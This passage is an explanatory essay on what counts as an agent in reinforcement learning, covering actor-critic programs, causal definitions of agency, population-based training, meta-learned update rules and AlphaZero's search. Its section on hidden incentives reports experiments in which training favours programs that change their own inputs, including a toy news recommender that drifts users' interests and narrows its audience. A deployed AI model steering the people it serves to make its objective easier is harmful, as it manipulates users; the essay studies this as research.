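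The actor maximises the critic's estimate for the action it takes, and the critic minimises the squared error between its estimate and the reward.

Neither part has reward as its objective. $Y$ doesn't contain $R$, and in $W$ the reward is only something to predict. If the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time and the critic's estimate is 0.7, the average squared error is 0.21, the same as if the mouse gets it 30% of the time and the estimate is 0.3. A mouse that never found any cheese would be better than either by the critic's objective, because the critic could predict that perfectly. Still, the program as a whole learns to get cheese.

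### Changing one thing at a time

Kenton and colleagues change one mechanism while holding others fixed to find out which part adapts to what. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the odds reverse as before, to 30% for right and 70% for left.

| What changes | What is held fixed | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world reverses | The critic, at 0.7 and 0.3 | The actor still chooses right | 30% |
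| The world reverses | The actor, choosing right | The critic's estimate for right falls to 0.3 | 30% |
| Someone swaps the critic's estimates | The world, in its original state | The actor switches to left | 30% |
| The world reverses | Neither part | The estimates reverse and the actor switches to left | 70% |

In the first case, the actor has no reason to change, because choosing right still gives it a $Y$ of 0.7, although the mouse now usually gets no cheese. In the second, keeping the old estimate of 0.7 would give the critic an average squared error of 0.37, and lowering it to 0.3 reduces the error to 0.21. In the third, the actor follows the false estimates and loses most of the cheese, but its objective stays at 0.7.

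The last case needs some exploration, as it did for the single learner. The analysis implicitly assumes this exploration, because it supposes that both parts have already settled on their best responses.

The critic therefore responds to the world, and the actor's policy responds to the world only through the critic. The critic would stop responding to changes in the ice if the mouse's position no longer affected the reward. By the causal definition, the actor and the critic are two agents with different objectives.

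### Leaving the actor out

The actor in this problem only picks the action with the larger number, so one might not want to call it an agent. Kenton and colleagues report that Christiano raised this possibility in 2019, as a challenge to a common method for working out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. The method starts from a diagram of causes and effects, and says that the system may have an incentive to control anything on a path from its decision to its objective.

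In a diagram with the critic as the only agent, the decision is the set of estimates and the objective is $W$. Within a single round, the estimates affect $W$ only through the prediction $Y$. They don't affect where the mouse goes in that round, because the critic influences the actor by changing its policy, and the diagram shows only what happens once the policy is in place. The mouse's position and the cheese are therefore not on the path from the estimates to $W$, so by this method the system isn't trying to influence either of them.

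Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, and the last row of the table shows why. When the ice changed, the program changed its action in a way that restored the supply of cheese. The diagram correctly shows that the critic has nothing to gain from steering the mouse, but the conclusion wrongly extends this to the whole program.

Adding the actor back as a second agent doesn't fully solve the problem, because the actor's own objective doesn't depend on the mouse's position either. Kenton and colleagues say that such systems need a notion of incentive that covers the two parts' joint influence.

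### One agent that pursues the reward

Another, simpler description leaves out the critic and both objectives and keeps only the action, the state and the reward. It has one agent, which adapts its choice to the ice and the cheese to get more reward. In this description, the agent has an incentive to influence the state, as expected. Kenton and colleagues presented the description as accurate but didn't prove it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove it in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*.

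They require a simple model to stay correct when someone intervenes. Changing something in the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simple model. Let $s_a$ be the chance that the mouse ends up in the right-hand square after action $a$, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the chances of finding cheese in the right-hand and left-hand squares. The critic's best estimates are

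$$Q(a) = s_a r_1 + (1 - s_a) r_0$$

and the actor picks the action with the larger estimate. But the right-hand side is also the expected reward for action $a$, which is what a single reward-maximising agent would compare. The two models therefore choose the same action for every possible setting of the ice and the cheese. The pair behaves as one agent whose goal is the reward, although neither member has that goal.

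Two agents can also share a goal without behaving as one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players who each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep choosing 0. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The players would act as one agent if each assumed, when choosing, that the other would respond to its choice.

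The procedure in *Discovering Agents* can't yet handle shared goals. Kenton and colleagues try it on a model in which a robot helps a person without directly observing the person's preferences. The robot and the person have the same objective, and the procedure wrongly counts them as one agent. The researchers acknowledge the error, which arises because the model breaks one of the procedure's assumptions.

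### What depends on the frame

The actor-critic program can be described as two agents, as a critic alone, or as a single reward-seeker, depending on which parts the description includes. Abel and colleagues argue that every system's agency depends on description in this way. They build on *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They say that judging whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior, arbitrary choice, and they call these choices together a "reference frame".

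The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Anna Harutyunyan used the same example in a 2020 essay. Gupta adds in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the line between actions and observations may move as an agent gains control over its environment. In the actor-critic program, a boundary drawn around the actor puts the critic in the environment, where its estimates act as a reward. The formalism allows this because, according to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

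To illustrate the source of action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird, which flaps its own wings, with a wall that moves only because a wrecking ball hits it. They argue that finding the source requires a causal model and, like Kenton and colleagues, that the result depends on which variables the model contains. The actor's choice responds to the critic's estimates if the model includes the critic, and directly to the ice and the cheese if it doesn't.

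Goals raise a similar problem, because behaviour alone doesn't determine what reward a system is pursuing. Abel and colleagues point out that even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Some further principle has to exclude such goals. The actor always follows the rule "take the larger number", but its choice changes with the critic's estimates. As with frozen policies, whether it adapts depends on whether one looks at the rule or the choice.

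Their technical support on boundaries comes from *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019). Atari programs usually shrink the screen image before the network processes it. One can treat this step as part of the agent or the environment, and the correct values may depend on that choice.

In a small example, two screens are equally likely and only one move is possible. The move earns 1 point on the first screen and nothing on the second, and the program estimates 0.5 for both. If the screens count as different states, the correct values are 1 and 0, and the program's average squared error is 0.25. If the shrinking belongs to the environment and makes the screens identical, the correct value is 0.5 and the error is 0. Jiang shows that the corresponding quantity in longer problems, the Bellman error (the average temporal-difference error for a given state and move),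 also depends on the boundary between agent and environment.

Even the best policy can change depending on what the agent observes. One of Jiang's examples works like a card game in which the player finally guesses the colour of a face-down card. Earlier moves can raise the chance of a red card from 50% to as much as 100%. A player who can't see the card should stack the deck and then guess red. A player who can see it will always guess correctly, and has no reason to stack the deck. In a computer game, the "card" is the state of the random-number generator, which the agent can see if its observations include the computer's memory. Jiang concludes that recordings of a player that sees the memory could be useless for training one that sees only the screen.

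But Jiang also found that moving the boundary on paper doesn't change what many learning algorithms do, because the program still receives the same data and computes the same numbers. It also doesn't change a given policy's average return from the usual starting states, which anyone can measure by running the policy. It does change which policy counts as best, and how far the program falls short of it. This supports Abel and colleagues on the boundary, but it doesn't mean that the program's behaviour depends on where we draw it.

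### Frames that predict and frames that fail

If the ice reverses and both parts of the actor-critic program can learn, the mouse will switch to left. The two-agent and one-agent descriptions of the program both predict this switch, but the critic-only description gives no reason to expect it.

Suppose someone locks the critic at 0.7 and 0.3 before the ice reverses. The one-agent description still predicts a switch to left, but the actor keeps choosing right. This doesn't contradict the proof by Jørgensen and colleagues, which covers only changes that the simple model can express. Locking the critic isn't one of those changes, because the simple model has no critic.

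The frames are therefore not equally good, although the most useful one depends on the purpose. The one-agent description is enough for someone who wants to know whether the program will try to influence the world, but an engineer who plans to correct the program by editing its critic needs the two-agent description. Asking whether there is "really" one agent or two adds little once it is clear which changes each description accounts for correctly.

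Preferring frames that predict well is itself a choice of frame, and some people have other purposes. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) also discusses which parts of a program's code are the agent, but its concern is moral status, and it allows that the larger program "may also matter in its own right". *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues against leaving so much to the observer and favors an account of how an agent initiates its own actions. But prediction and intervention are the obvious tests when the question is what a trained system will do if its circumstances change.

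Jørgensen and colleagues also ran such a test on simulated voters. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute, and the experimenters changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with preferences, and compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the outcome would stay the same as before the change.

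| How each country decides | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as one agent worked very well under the first two systems but was worse than useless under the third, presumably because the outcome depended heavily on which citizen happened to be chosen. The voters were simple simulations, and the first system was certain to fit because its combined preferences have the form that the model assumes. The second system, median voting, had no such guarantee.

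A frame can also avoid failure by predicting nothing. Anything is an agent if its goal is a constant, since every action then serves the goal equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring a "non-trivial" agent to behave differently in at least two settings of the surrounding mechanisms. They also prove that if none of the parts behind a decision changes its policy in response to anything else, combining them can't produce a non-trivial agent, provided that the simpler model keeps different inputs distinct. So if the engineers freeze both the actor and the critic, grouping the two together won't restore the adaptation that made them one agent.

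## Training loops as pursuers of goals

Freezing a program stops it from adapting, so perhaps the goal belongs to whatever does the adapting. That could be the learning algorithm, or an outer loop that trains many learners and keeps the successful ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that the two can work against each other. They gave simple learners credit only for immediate reward, and the learners took it, as intended. When they added an outer loop that copied the better performers over the worse ones, many learners gave up immediate reward in a way that brought more reward later, although the rewards were the same.

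The practical concern was recommendation systems. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The program can score higher by learning to predict its readers better, or by changing them until their clicks are easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues call a change that a program causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". They don't think such changes are always bad, since a good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. But this company wanted the program to predict better without changing its readers. An incentive to change the readers is "hidden" if the learner would never act on it, however long the training, and "revealed" if the learner would eventually act on it.

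### A dilemma against one's past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Krueger and colleagues adapted the game so that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

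Defecting raises the reward on the current step by half a point and lowers it on the next step by a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −½.

The policy is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting, and the learner doesn't observe its previous move. REINFORCE trains it with a discount factor of 0, so only the immediate reward affects the update. The researchers want the learner to defect. If it cooperates, training has somehow favoured later reward, which the discount factor was meant to exclude.

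Let $p$ be the probability of cooperating. The reward is 1 if the last move was to cooperate, minus ½ if the present move is, minus another ½. With the last move held fixed, raising $p$ from 0 to 1 lowers the expected reward by ½. But a learner that has played with the same $p$ for some time earns, on average,

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

which rises by ½ over the same range. REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 follows the first slope, because it gives a move no credit for what happens on the next step. Without an outer loop, the learners almost never came to cooperate.

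### How copying favours cooperation

The outer loop was population-based training, or PBT, which engineers normally use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks them by performance and replaces the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%, including their parameters and settings. It then changes every learner's settings slightly at random, and training continues.

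Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. Even a single step's reward can favour patience, because in the table a learner that cooperated on the previous step gets a higher reward than one that defected, whatever either does on the present step. The present move therefore affects a learner's rank only among learners that made the same previous move. A learner that usually cooperates is more likely to have cooperated on the previous step, and so to rank higher. So PBT tends to copy cooperative policies, while REINFORCE makes each policy less cooperative between rounds of copying.

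The outcome depends on how much selection there is. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that cooperation became established in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying. Short intervals leave less time for REINFORCE to undo the effect of the copying, and a large population is more likely to contain some unusually cooperative learners. PBT also copies the learning rate, which started anywhere between 0.01 and 1, so it may have favoured learners that were slow to unlearn cooperation.

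Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step. To show how, Krueger and colleagues take five learners that all cooperate and don't learn by themselves, and let one switch to defecting. They describe the first two of the rounds below, and the others follow from the rewards.

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Other three | What PBT does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies learner 1 over learner 2 |
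| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies learner 2 over learner 1, with no effect |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1, with no effect |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2, with no effect |
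| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Nothing changes |

Defection spreads to learner 2 because a new defector still benefits from its own earlier cooperation. By round 3 both defectors have used up that benefit, and the cooperators outrank them. Nothing in this process predicts that defection will stop being advantageous.

Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms. One was that the outer loop measures performance over a longer period than the learners do. To isolate it, they replaced PBT with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

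The other mechanism is that a learner's present policy is a clue to its previous move. To isolate it, Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, also with a discount factor of 0. The program made the move with the higher estimated reward 90% of the time and a random move otherwise, so it tended to repeat itself. In a run of defections, only the first can earn ½ and the rest earn −½, which lowers the average for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs the program went on cooperating most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. This happened only when the program started with a made-up memory of a bad defection and a first state of "cooperated". Without these, it always learned to defect. Still, the cooperating programs repeatedly gave up immediate reward with no outer loop and no credit for later reward, so cooperation in this game is poor evidence that anything is aiming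 at future reward.

### Swapping the games

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the game. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In the dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without PBT, though 10 learners with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning programs became mostly cooperative with swapping.

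Context swapping is also close to the experiment needed to test for an agent under the causal definition, because it changes what a learner's actions lead to. It leaves the immediate payoffs unchanged, so a short-sighted learner has no reason to behave differently and keeps defecting. The population under PBT, however, switches from cooperating to defecting. By the causal definition, then, the training process as a whole adapts to later reward, although the learning algorithm inside it does not.

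It doesn't follow that the process aims to maximise reward. With swapping, cooperating improves a rival's score, so PBT favours defection, even though a population of cooperators would still earn 0 each and a population of defectors −½ each. PBT selects for doing better than the other learners, which coincides with doing well only when each learner keeps the benefits of its own actions.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in supervised learning. A program had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of 0. Predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected squared error on the current step, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the current expected error by about 0.25 and, if the other number has a variance of 1, lowers the next step's error by 1. Programs trained with ordinary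 gradient descent didn't learn to do this, but programs trained with PBT often did.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network chose an article to display at the top and learned to predict clicks. Users became more loyal to the service if they liked the top article, and seeing a topic always increased their interest in it. The researchers trained 20 networks at a time, each with its own audience. In half the experiments, they replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones every 10 steps.

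With copying, the networks became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience changed faster too, typically shrinking to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Some drift was certain, because the researchers had built it into the simulation. To check whether the extra drift was just a side effect of faster learning, they compared networks of equal accuracy. Copying was associated with less drift than usual below 60% accuracy and more above it.

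Context swapping didn't help here. Each network's audience had developed differently, so what worked for one might not work for another. Swapping mainly slowed down learning in the networks trained without copying. Krueger and colleagues call the recommender an extremely crude picture of reality, but it suggests that a remedy that works when all the environments are identical may fail once users have their own histories.

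### Selection and control

PBT resembles a search through possible policies, but it differs from an ordinary search in a way that explains these results. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes ordinary search as a selection process, which can try any option, find out how good it is, and try another. Trying one option doesn't affect how good the next one will be, and only the final choice matters. A control process has only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several routes and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

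PBT is a selection process that tries policies and keeps the good ones. In the dilemma, trying a policy changes the state in which PBT next measures it. A policy can therefore score well because of how it has changed its surroundings, so PBT can end up favouring policies that steer them. Context swapping mostly removes this effect, because a learner's move no longer affects its own next score.

At each step, gradient descent computes how the error on the current data would change if the weights moved slightly, then moves them in the direction that reduces the error. This calculation leaves out the outputs' effect on later data unless the designers add it, for example by setting a discount factor above 0. PBT doesn't calculate that effect either, but it compares learners by scores that already reflect the results of their earlier actions. Neither procedure represents the future. By Turner's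 internal-planning criterion, nothing in the dilemma experiment is agentic, since the policy is one number and the outer loop only sorts and copies learners.

Demski observes that researchers originally developed reinforcement learning for control, but now often use it "to produce effective agents, rather than as an effective agent". They trained DQN this way, and the points it lost while learning did not matter as long as the finished player was good.

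Demski has several doubts about the distinction between selection and control. A bandit learner can try any option at any time, which suggests selection, but it has to accept every result, which suggests control. A clever search algorithm can run only so many tests, so choosing which option to test next is a control problem within the search. The two terms may therefore describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about them. For training loops, the useful question is whether one trial affects the next, which has a definite answer in each case.

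### Learners that never stop

The case for calling the learning algorithm an agent is strongest when learning never ends. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues want researchers to study this kind of learning instead of programs that find a solution and stop. Researchers have a mathematical reason to look for a final solution, because the standard formal model of an environment, the Markov decision process, always has at least one best policy that never needs to change. But Abel and colleagues also cite the field's main textbook, in which Sutton and Barto write that an agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", whether or not it ever reaches the maximum.

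If learning never stops, there is no frozen policy to call the agent. The policy at any moment is the learner's latest state, while the rule that revises it persists. Every result also counts, so such learning is control in Demski's sense. Kenton and colleagues, who already count the training system as an agent, could also count a learner that trains for its whole life as one.

But a learner can adapt endlessly without having much of a goal. The short-sighted learner in the dilemma can keep learning forever, and its average reward will still settle at −½ per step, the lowest that any fixed policy can earn. If it pursues anything, it pursues the reward of the present step. Abel and colleagues leave open what the aim of learning should be when a task has no solution, and how to measure progress towards that aim. They also warn against treating a particular algorithm, such as Q-learning, as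 a general model of an agent, since it is only one example of the logic an agent might use.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) look to evolution for a better model. They draw on novelty search, a method that favours new behaviour over high reward, and on theories of how life and agency began. Their approach would separate adaptation from reward altogether, but it makes the purpose of the process, if any, harder to identify.

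### The comparison with natural selection

People often describe natural selection as an agent that designs organisms, and an outer loop that copies successful learners invites the same description. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), according to Wilson's review, the philosopher Samir Okasha separates claims about the organisms that evolve from claims about the process itself. Biologists may say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it, which treats the cactus as an agent with the goal of surviving. Okasha thinks that such talk is often justified. He is much more doubtful about treating natural selection as the agent, because he finds no general theoretical reason to believe that it maximises fitness. The models in which it does rely on assumptions that don't always hold. The swapped learners are a small example of selection failing to maximise, because PBT spreads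 defection among them even though defection leaves them all worse off.

Okasha also requires an evolved thing to have "unity of purpose" before treating it as an agent, meaning that its traits evolved because they serve a single goal. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes cause male sterility, which helps those genes spread but can't be described as a goal of the plant. Krueger and colleagues' training system has a similar conflict, because REINFORCE pushes its learners towards defecting while PBT pushes the population towards cooperating. The system as a whole is therefore a poor candidate for an agent by Okasha's condition.

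Wilson thinks the condition is too strict if it rules out every conflict. People have conflicting aims and are still agents, so unity is probably a matter of degree. That seems true of training systems too. With a large population and a short interval, copying determines the outcome so consistently that "it favours later reward" describes the whole system well. With a small population and a long interval, "it favours immediate reward" describes it better.

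*Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* makes a more limited use of the comparison. It borrows a model from economics in which a principal has goals but can act only through agents that it controls indirectly. Here the principal is natural selection, although it is said to lack agency. The model is meant to explain why organisms have preferences for things other than fitness. Selection works too slowly to direct an organism's behaviour in new situations, so the organism needs preferences of its own. In reinforcement learning, the principals are real people who choose the reward.

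### The people who want the reward

Researchers more clearly want high reward than any part of their software does. They compare algorithms by the return that the trained policies earn, abandon those that do badly and develop those that do well. This is also an outer loop that compares histories, but the people running it can also plan ahead. On this account, people supply the goal and the algorithm does most of the adapting, so the training process can have reward as a goal even if the trained policy does not want reward.

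Researchers usually look for methods that earn high reward in many different tasks, with little data and computing power, so their goal is broader than any reward function they write. Someone who only wanted a high score in one Atari game could often write a program for it by hand.

A reward function may also be unable to express what people want. Abel and colleagues report work by Bowling and others showing that a reward can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes. Someone who thinks that happiness and justice can't be compared has no such ranking, and any reward function will impose one. Another axiom excludes some common attitudes to risk. So when people turn a purpose into a reward, part of the purpose may be lost before training begins.

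People can also change what the training process favours without meaning to. An engineer might add PBT only to find a good learning rate, but the dilemma experiment shows that PBT can also change which rewards count. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only the ends, while the choice of algorithm helps to determine the means. Attributing the goal to the people therefore explains where the reward came from, but it doesn't predict what their training system will do.

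### Learning rules that training produced

People wrote all the learning rules discussed so far. Google DeepMind researchers Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained one instead. In their system, DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network replaces a formula such as the Q-learning update. It takes in an agent's rewards and predictions and produces targets for the agent's policy and next predictions. The meta-network's weights start out random, so at first it is a random learning rule.

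A large population of agents then learns by this rule, each in its own environment. The researchers' software estimates how well the agents perform, then works back through their updates to calculate how to change the meta-network so that agents trained by it would do better. This gives a direction in which to change the rule, whereas PBT just copies the winners. *AI that develops its own algorithms* (Lehman, 2025) describes the arrangement as layers, with the agents at the bottom, the meta-network above them, and the researchers' own algorithm improving the meta-network.

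Oh and colleagues trained one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and found that it also worked well in environments it hadn't been trained on. A later version, Disco103, was trained on 103 environments. The researchers hadn't specified what some of the agents' predictions should mean, and some of these turned out to carry information about upcoming large rewards.

On Butlin's instrumental view, such a rule has a stronger claim to be an agent than Q-learning, because people wrote the Q-learning formula, whereas training shaped the meta-network's outputs according to how well the resulting agents performed. Its goal, in Butlin's thin sense, would be that other programs earn reward. The rule can also be frozen, as Disco103 is when people use it to train new agents, so that the agents still change but the way they change is fixed. A frozen rule may then meet conditions that its training did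 not prepare it for. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) studies one such case, in which an agent that learns by Disco103 has to cooperate with a teammate that is also learning.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, removed most of the human purpose from the rewards by training a rule of the same type on 16 games made from random neural networks, in which success was of no use to anyone. In each game, the agent lost half a point whenever its move differed from that of a randomly generated strategy, and it gained or lost up to half a point according to a random score for the state it reached. New agents still learned better with the trained rule than with the untrained one on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. In Acrobot, where the player has to swing a jointed arm upwards, agents averaged −227 with the trained rule and −499 with the untrained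 one.

DQN still did better on most of the games, scoring −82 in Acrobot, and the new rule was unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents with the untrained rule. Gaspard also trained only one rule, so it is unclear how often the method would succeed. But the experiment separates two goals that usually go together. The agents learned to earn rewards that meant nothing to anyone, while Gaspard wanted a good learning rule. He also picked the games, keeping only those in which an ordinary learner could beat simple patterns of moves.

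Other recent work automates part of the researchers' own loop. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which language models look for better ways to train language models by reinforcement learning. The system started from GRPO, a standard algorithm, tested 64 candidates, and found some that substantially improved results in mathematics.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite the code of three standard algorithms, including DQN. Each candidate first trained a policy for 50,000 steps. The promising ones went on to 200,000 steps, and five finalists trained for a million steps with three different random seeds. The search improved on the original program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40%, 84% and 32% for the three algorithms.

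Some of these gains are less reliable than they appear from the totals. In one robot task, the average return rose from 6.8 to 965, but the three runs averaged to get 965 scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9. When Li and colleagues started from stronger programs published by others, the median gain was 2.6%.

The language models could also rewrite how a program processes its rewards, for instance by adding a bonus for exploring, so a learner could train on a different reward from the one in the original task. But Li and colleagues ranked the candidates by the trained policy's return on the original task, so a change to the reward survived only if it raised the score on the measure they had chosen.

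## AlphaZero and the place of the aim to win

A frozen DQN no longer uses its reward, but AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) that DeepMind published in 2017, still scores games after training. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and whenever one reaches the end of the game, it scores the result as a win, a loss or a draw. This makes its aim to win easier to locate than DQN's aim of a high score, but the aim enters the program in several places.

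### From a position to a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$ of the board position $s$, with weights $\theta$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and $v$ estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

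The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, and most of its details come from AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it builds a tree of positions that could follow from the present one. For each move $a$ in each position $s$, the tree stores the network's probability $P(s,a)$, called the prior, the number of visits $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions reached through that move. The tree grows by one position at a time:

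1. Starting from the present position, the program keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position, which gives a value and priors for the next moves. If the game is over, the rules supply the value instead.
3. The program passes the value back along the path, where it counts as good for one player and bad for the other. Each move on the path gains a visit, and its average changes to include the new value.

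The score in step 1 is

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{c \, \sqrt{n}}{1 + N(s,a)} \times P(s,a)$$

where $n$ is the total number of visits to all the moves in position $s$, and the constant $c$ sets how much the program explores. The first term is high for moves that have led to good positions. The second is high for moves that the network recommends and the search has rarely tried.

Suppose there are only two moves, $c$ is 1, and the search has visited each move once. Move A has a prior of 0.7 and an average value of 0. Move B has a prior of 0.3 and an average value of 0.6. Their scores are

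$$\text{A: } 0 + 0.7 \times \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} = 0.495 \qquad \text{B: } 0.6 + 0.3 \times \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} = 0.812$$

The network recommends A, but the search visits B next because B has led to a better position. If the two averages stayed the same, B would receive 768 of the first 800 visits.

When the search ends, AlphaZero chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. Visit counts are more reliable than average evaluations, because an average can rest on a few lucky evaluations, whereas a move with many visits has kept scoring well as the search continued. In matches, AlphaZero plays the most visited move. During training, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which makes the games more varied. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues trace one search from a match against Stockfish,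 a champion chess program. AlphaZero considered advancing a pawn to c6 but eventually advanced a different pawn to d5.

### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays both sides of every game. When a game ends, the rules give its outcome $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + k \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

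The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual outcome. The second moves the network's probabilities towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The third keeps the weights small.

In the example, the search gave A 4% of its visits and B 96%. With the network's priors of 0.7 and 0.3, the second term is 1.17. It would fall to its minimum of 0.17 if the priors matched the visits, so training raises the prior for B. Later searches of similar positions then start with better priors. If the network had estimated the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term would be 0.64, and training would raise the estimate too.

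The game's outcome appears only in the first term of the loss. The move probabilities are trained to match the search, much as the copy of DQN was trained to match DQN's moves. Butlin denies that such a copy is an agent, because its training doesn't depend on what its moves lead to. His distinction between the two kinds of training therefore applies within AlphaZero's network, where one output is trained on results and the other by imitation. The training loop as a whole still depends on consequences, since the search that the probabilities imitate uses value estimates learned from finished games.

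Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to imitate human Go players, and combined it with search as well. It correctly predicted 54% of professional players' moves, compared with 49% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player defeated it within a day of starting to train. The people in those games were presumably trying to win, yet the network that copied them more closely won less often.

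### Reversing the sign

Suppose an engineer takes the trained AlphaZero and, without changing the network's weights, reverses the sign of every value that the search passes back, including the scores of finished games. The average for B becomes −0.6, and its score falls to −0.6 + 0.212 = −0.388.

| Values | Move | Prior | Average value | Score after one visit each | Visits out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
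| As trained | A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.495 | 32 |
| As trained | B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.812 | 768 |
| Reversed | A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.495 | 787 |
| Reversed | B | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.388 | 13 |

The program now plays A, without any retraining. The network's estimates of who is winning are just as useful for losing, and the program uses them to win only because a sign in the search makes it follow the highest values instead of the lowest.

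The reversal doesn't change the network's move probabilities, or priors. If the engineer also switched off the search and always played the move with the highest prior, the program would keep playing its usual moves, and changing them would take new training. Training the program to win has therefore shaped the priors too, and no single sign change would reverse that effect.

The value estimates also depend on the aim to win, since they come from games in which both sides had that aim. The reversed program would therefore be bad at a version of chess in which getting checkmated wins. For example, a player left with only a king would be in trouble in that game, because an opponent who also wants to lose can refuse to give checkmate, but the reversed estimates would rate the position as excellent.

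If an engineer reversed only the network's estimates, the program would steer towards lost positions. Once the search could reach a position where the program was checkmated, the unchanged scoring rule would count that as a loss, and the program would try to avoid it. In normal play, the network's estimates and the scoring rule agree, so nobody notices that they are two separate sources of value.

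The trick also works without search. DQN, too, picks the largest of several estimates, and an engineer could make it play badly by having it pick the smallest. The example therefore shows that a program chooses by value estimates, but not that it plans. The difference between the two appears when the change isn't a simple reversal. Suppose the engineer edits AlphaZero's rules so that a player who delivers stalemate, normally a draw, wins the game. The program would pursue stalemate as soon as the search found one, although the network would still rate the positions leading up to it as drawn. The frozen DQN contains no scoring rule to edit.

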